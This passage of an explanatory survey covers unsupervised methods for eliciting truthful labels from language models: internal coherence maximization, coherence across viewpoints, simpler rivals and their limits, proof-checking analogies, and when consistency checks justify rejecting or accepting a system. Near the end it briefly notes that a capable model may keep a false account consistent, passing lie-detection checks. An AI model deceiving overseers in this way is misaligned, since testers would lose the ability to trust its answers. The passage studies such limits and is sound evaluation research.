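Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more consistency rules would solve the problem. Representing what different people, political groups and cultures believe helps a language model predict text. Any one of these sets of beliefs can satisfy the same rules as the model's own knowledge, including rules that involve three or more answers.

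### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second criterion. Their method, *internal coherence maximization*, labels a set of claims as true or false so that the model can predict each label from all the others. Labels score highly if they have a high value of

$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{ all other claims and labels})-I,$$

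where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, I counts contradictions between labels, and α sets how much predictability matters relative to contradictions. The search usually starts with eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label that the model considers most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score, and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, which helps it escape from poor solutions.

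One of the paper's examples has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two comparisons between cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Logic requires the labels within each pair to differ, which allows both "false, true, false, true" and "true, false, true, false". The method selects the first because it fits what the model has learned about the word "harmless" from its training text, which is information from outside the consistency rules.

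The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models on new examples after they learned from different labels. The last column shows the best result with contrast-consistent search.

| Task | Labels from coherence | Correct labels | Crowdsourced labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking math solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | | 67.0% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | | 63.0% |
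| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | | |

People guessed the blogger's gender correctly only 60% of the time, so the method can bring out abilities that human graders lack. On a larger scale, Wen and colleagues used it to train a model that scores replies, then used those scores to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with human labels.

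They attribute most of this success to predictability. The logical rules mainly prevented trivial solutions, such as giving every claim the same label, which were a serious problem only on some tasks. The method did no better than guessing on a task designed to be impossible, where the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule.

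*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains theoretically where the missing supervision comes from. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the joint probability the model gives them. It proves a guarantee on accuracy that is strongest when the model's probabilities are close to those of the process that produced the true answers. A coherent set of answers is therefore likely to be accurate if the model learned the subject well in training. If the model learned a common error, the most coherent answers may contain it.

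### Coherence with different viewpoints

The same method can produce opposing sets of answers. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) applied it separately to groups such as Democrats, Republicans and the citizens of various countries. For each group, the method looked for the survey answers that best predicted each other. Llama 3.1 70B then used these as examples to predict the group's answers to new questions.

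On questions divided by political party, the method's accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 81.0% using the group's real answers as examples. Examples that were equally accurate but less coherent gave results about eight percentage points lower, so coherence helped beyond label accuracy. But coherence led to the opinions of whichever group the prompt described. When two groups disagree about a fact, the method can fit both groups' answers, so it can't determine which is right.

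Later tests found other limits. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) recovered much of the benefit with simpler methods in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. Giving a model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between its accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correctly labeled ones. This probably worked because the examples showed the model what kind of task it was. Reusing the model's own predictions as examples, after making them logically consistent, closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

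They also had trouble reproducing the original method. When they applied its published code to choosing the better reply, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and a user without correct answers to compare against wouldn't have known when to stop.

For the task about misconceptions, the consistency rule relied on the answer key. It required answers to the same question to get the same label exactly when their true labels matched. For example, under this rule, four answers to a question about Europe's biggest non-capital city had to be either all true or all false. Each answer named a different city, so they couldn't all be true, which meant they were all false. Part of the high accuracy on this task may therefore come from the answer key.

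In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested similar methods on harder data. Instead of internal coherence maximization, they used a technique that reuses predictions and takes less compute. When prompts for math problems included a character's opinion about which solution was right, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When prompts asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments as about math. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed in real use, because people would rely on these methods where they have no correct answers to compare with.

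### What would anchor the checks

A tester needs information from outside the rules to connect consistency with truth. The simplest source is a set of questions with known answers, mixed in with the others. By the rule of three, if a model answers 300 such questions without an error, its error rate on similar questions is below 1% with 95% confidence.

The rules determine how much a tester can infer from a known answer about other answers. If a function of 100 bits is linear, its values at the 100 inputs that contain a single 1 determine its values at all of its more than 10³⁰ inputs. To determine the ranking of 100 drafts, a tester needs at least the 99 comparisons between drafts adjacent in the ranking. If claims are unrelated, a tester can infer nothing from one answer about the others (own derivations).

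The known answers also have to resemble the unknown ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model. A tester without labels for the hard task couldn't have known which result to expect.

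If people can check only a few answers, the choice of questions matters. Mahbub and colleagues found that the model's predictions improved more when people answered the questions it was least certain about than when they answered the same number of arbitrary questions.

The second kind of anchor is a constraint that depends on the content of the statement. Such constraints appear in *probabilistically checkable proofs*, which let a verifier confirm a claim by reading only a few randomly chosen places in a long proof.

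A small example shows how this works (own example). Someone claims that three bits satisfy these equations, where 1 + 1 = 0:

$$u_1+u_2=1,\qquad u_2+u_3=1,\qquad u_1+u_3=1.$$

The claim is false. Each bit appears twice, so the left sides add up to 0, but the right sides add up to 1. The person's supposed proof is a table f that lists the sum of every selection of the three bits. For example, f(101) is supposed to be u₁ + u₃.

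The verifier first applies the linearity test, which checks that the entries are consistent with each other. Every choice of the three bits produces a table that passes, so this test alone would never detect the false claim. The verifier also picks some of the equations at random, adds them, and checks the result against the table. Adding the first two equations gives u₁ + u₃ = 0, so f(101) must be 0.

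Whatever the bits are, at least one equation is false. A random selection of equations produces a wrong sum with probability 1/2, because adding or removing a false equation switches the result between right and wrong. The probability that ten such checks all miss the error is 1 in 1,024. Longer proofs use the same two kinds of checks on quadratic equations, which can express any claim that has a short conventional proof.

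The linearity test resembles the consistency checks on language models because it examines only how answers fit together. The second check uses the equations themselves. Nobody has comparable equations for "Will this bridge close by 2035?", and the rules for negation and implication are not specific to this bridge. The guarantee also requires the table to be fixed before the verifier chooses what to read, but a language model may change its answers between sessions.

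### Rejecting, ranking and accepting a system

Consistency checks are most reliable for rejecting a system, because one confirmed violation shows that at least one of its answers is wrong. But rejecting a system over a single violation is too strict for most purposes. The chess engine Leela, for example, contradicts itself and still plays better than any human.

A more useful specification sets a maximum error rate. If it allows at most 1% of comparisons to be wrong, a cycle rate above 3% is enough to reject the judge, because the error rate must be at least a third of the cycle rate (own derivation). The tester still has to allow for sampling error and confirm that a true ranking exists.

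Fluri and colleagues also point out that a forecast can influence the event it predicts. Suppose a widely trusted system publishes a 90% chance that a bank will fail, and the bank fails because customers then withdraw their money. If the system had published 5%, the bank might have survived (own example). Each of two contradictory forecasts could be accurate if it were the one published, so the contradiction doesn't prove that either would have been wrong.

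Ranking systems by their violation rates is less reliable. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would rank first, ahead of a careful judge that sometimes errs. Fluri and colleagues found that consistency didn't necessarily match performance, even among superhuman chess engines. Paleka and colleagues found correlations between forecasters' consistency and their accuracy, which suggests that some rules can help compare similar systems.

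Developers can also lower a violation rate without improving the forecasts. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write the opposite question and then answer both together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, which would have looked like a large improvement in a ranking based only on negation. But strong violations of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

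Consistency checks alone can't justify accepting a system, since false answers can pass all of them. Fluri and colleagues suggest the checks might help detect lies, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. But a capable model may also be able to keep a false account consistent, just as it can represent the beliefs of a character.

Accepting a system therefore requires testing it against known answers from the same kind of task. For a forecast about 2040, the closest available evidence is the system's record on events that have already been decided, most of them months rather than years after the forecast. A tester who relies on that record has to assume that the system's long-range errors resemble its short-range ones, and consistency checks can't confirm that assumption.
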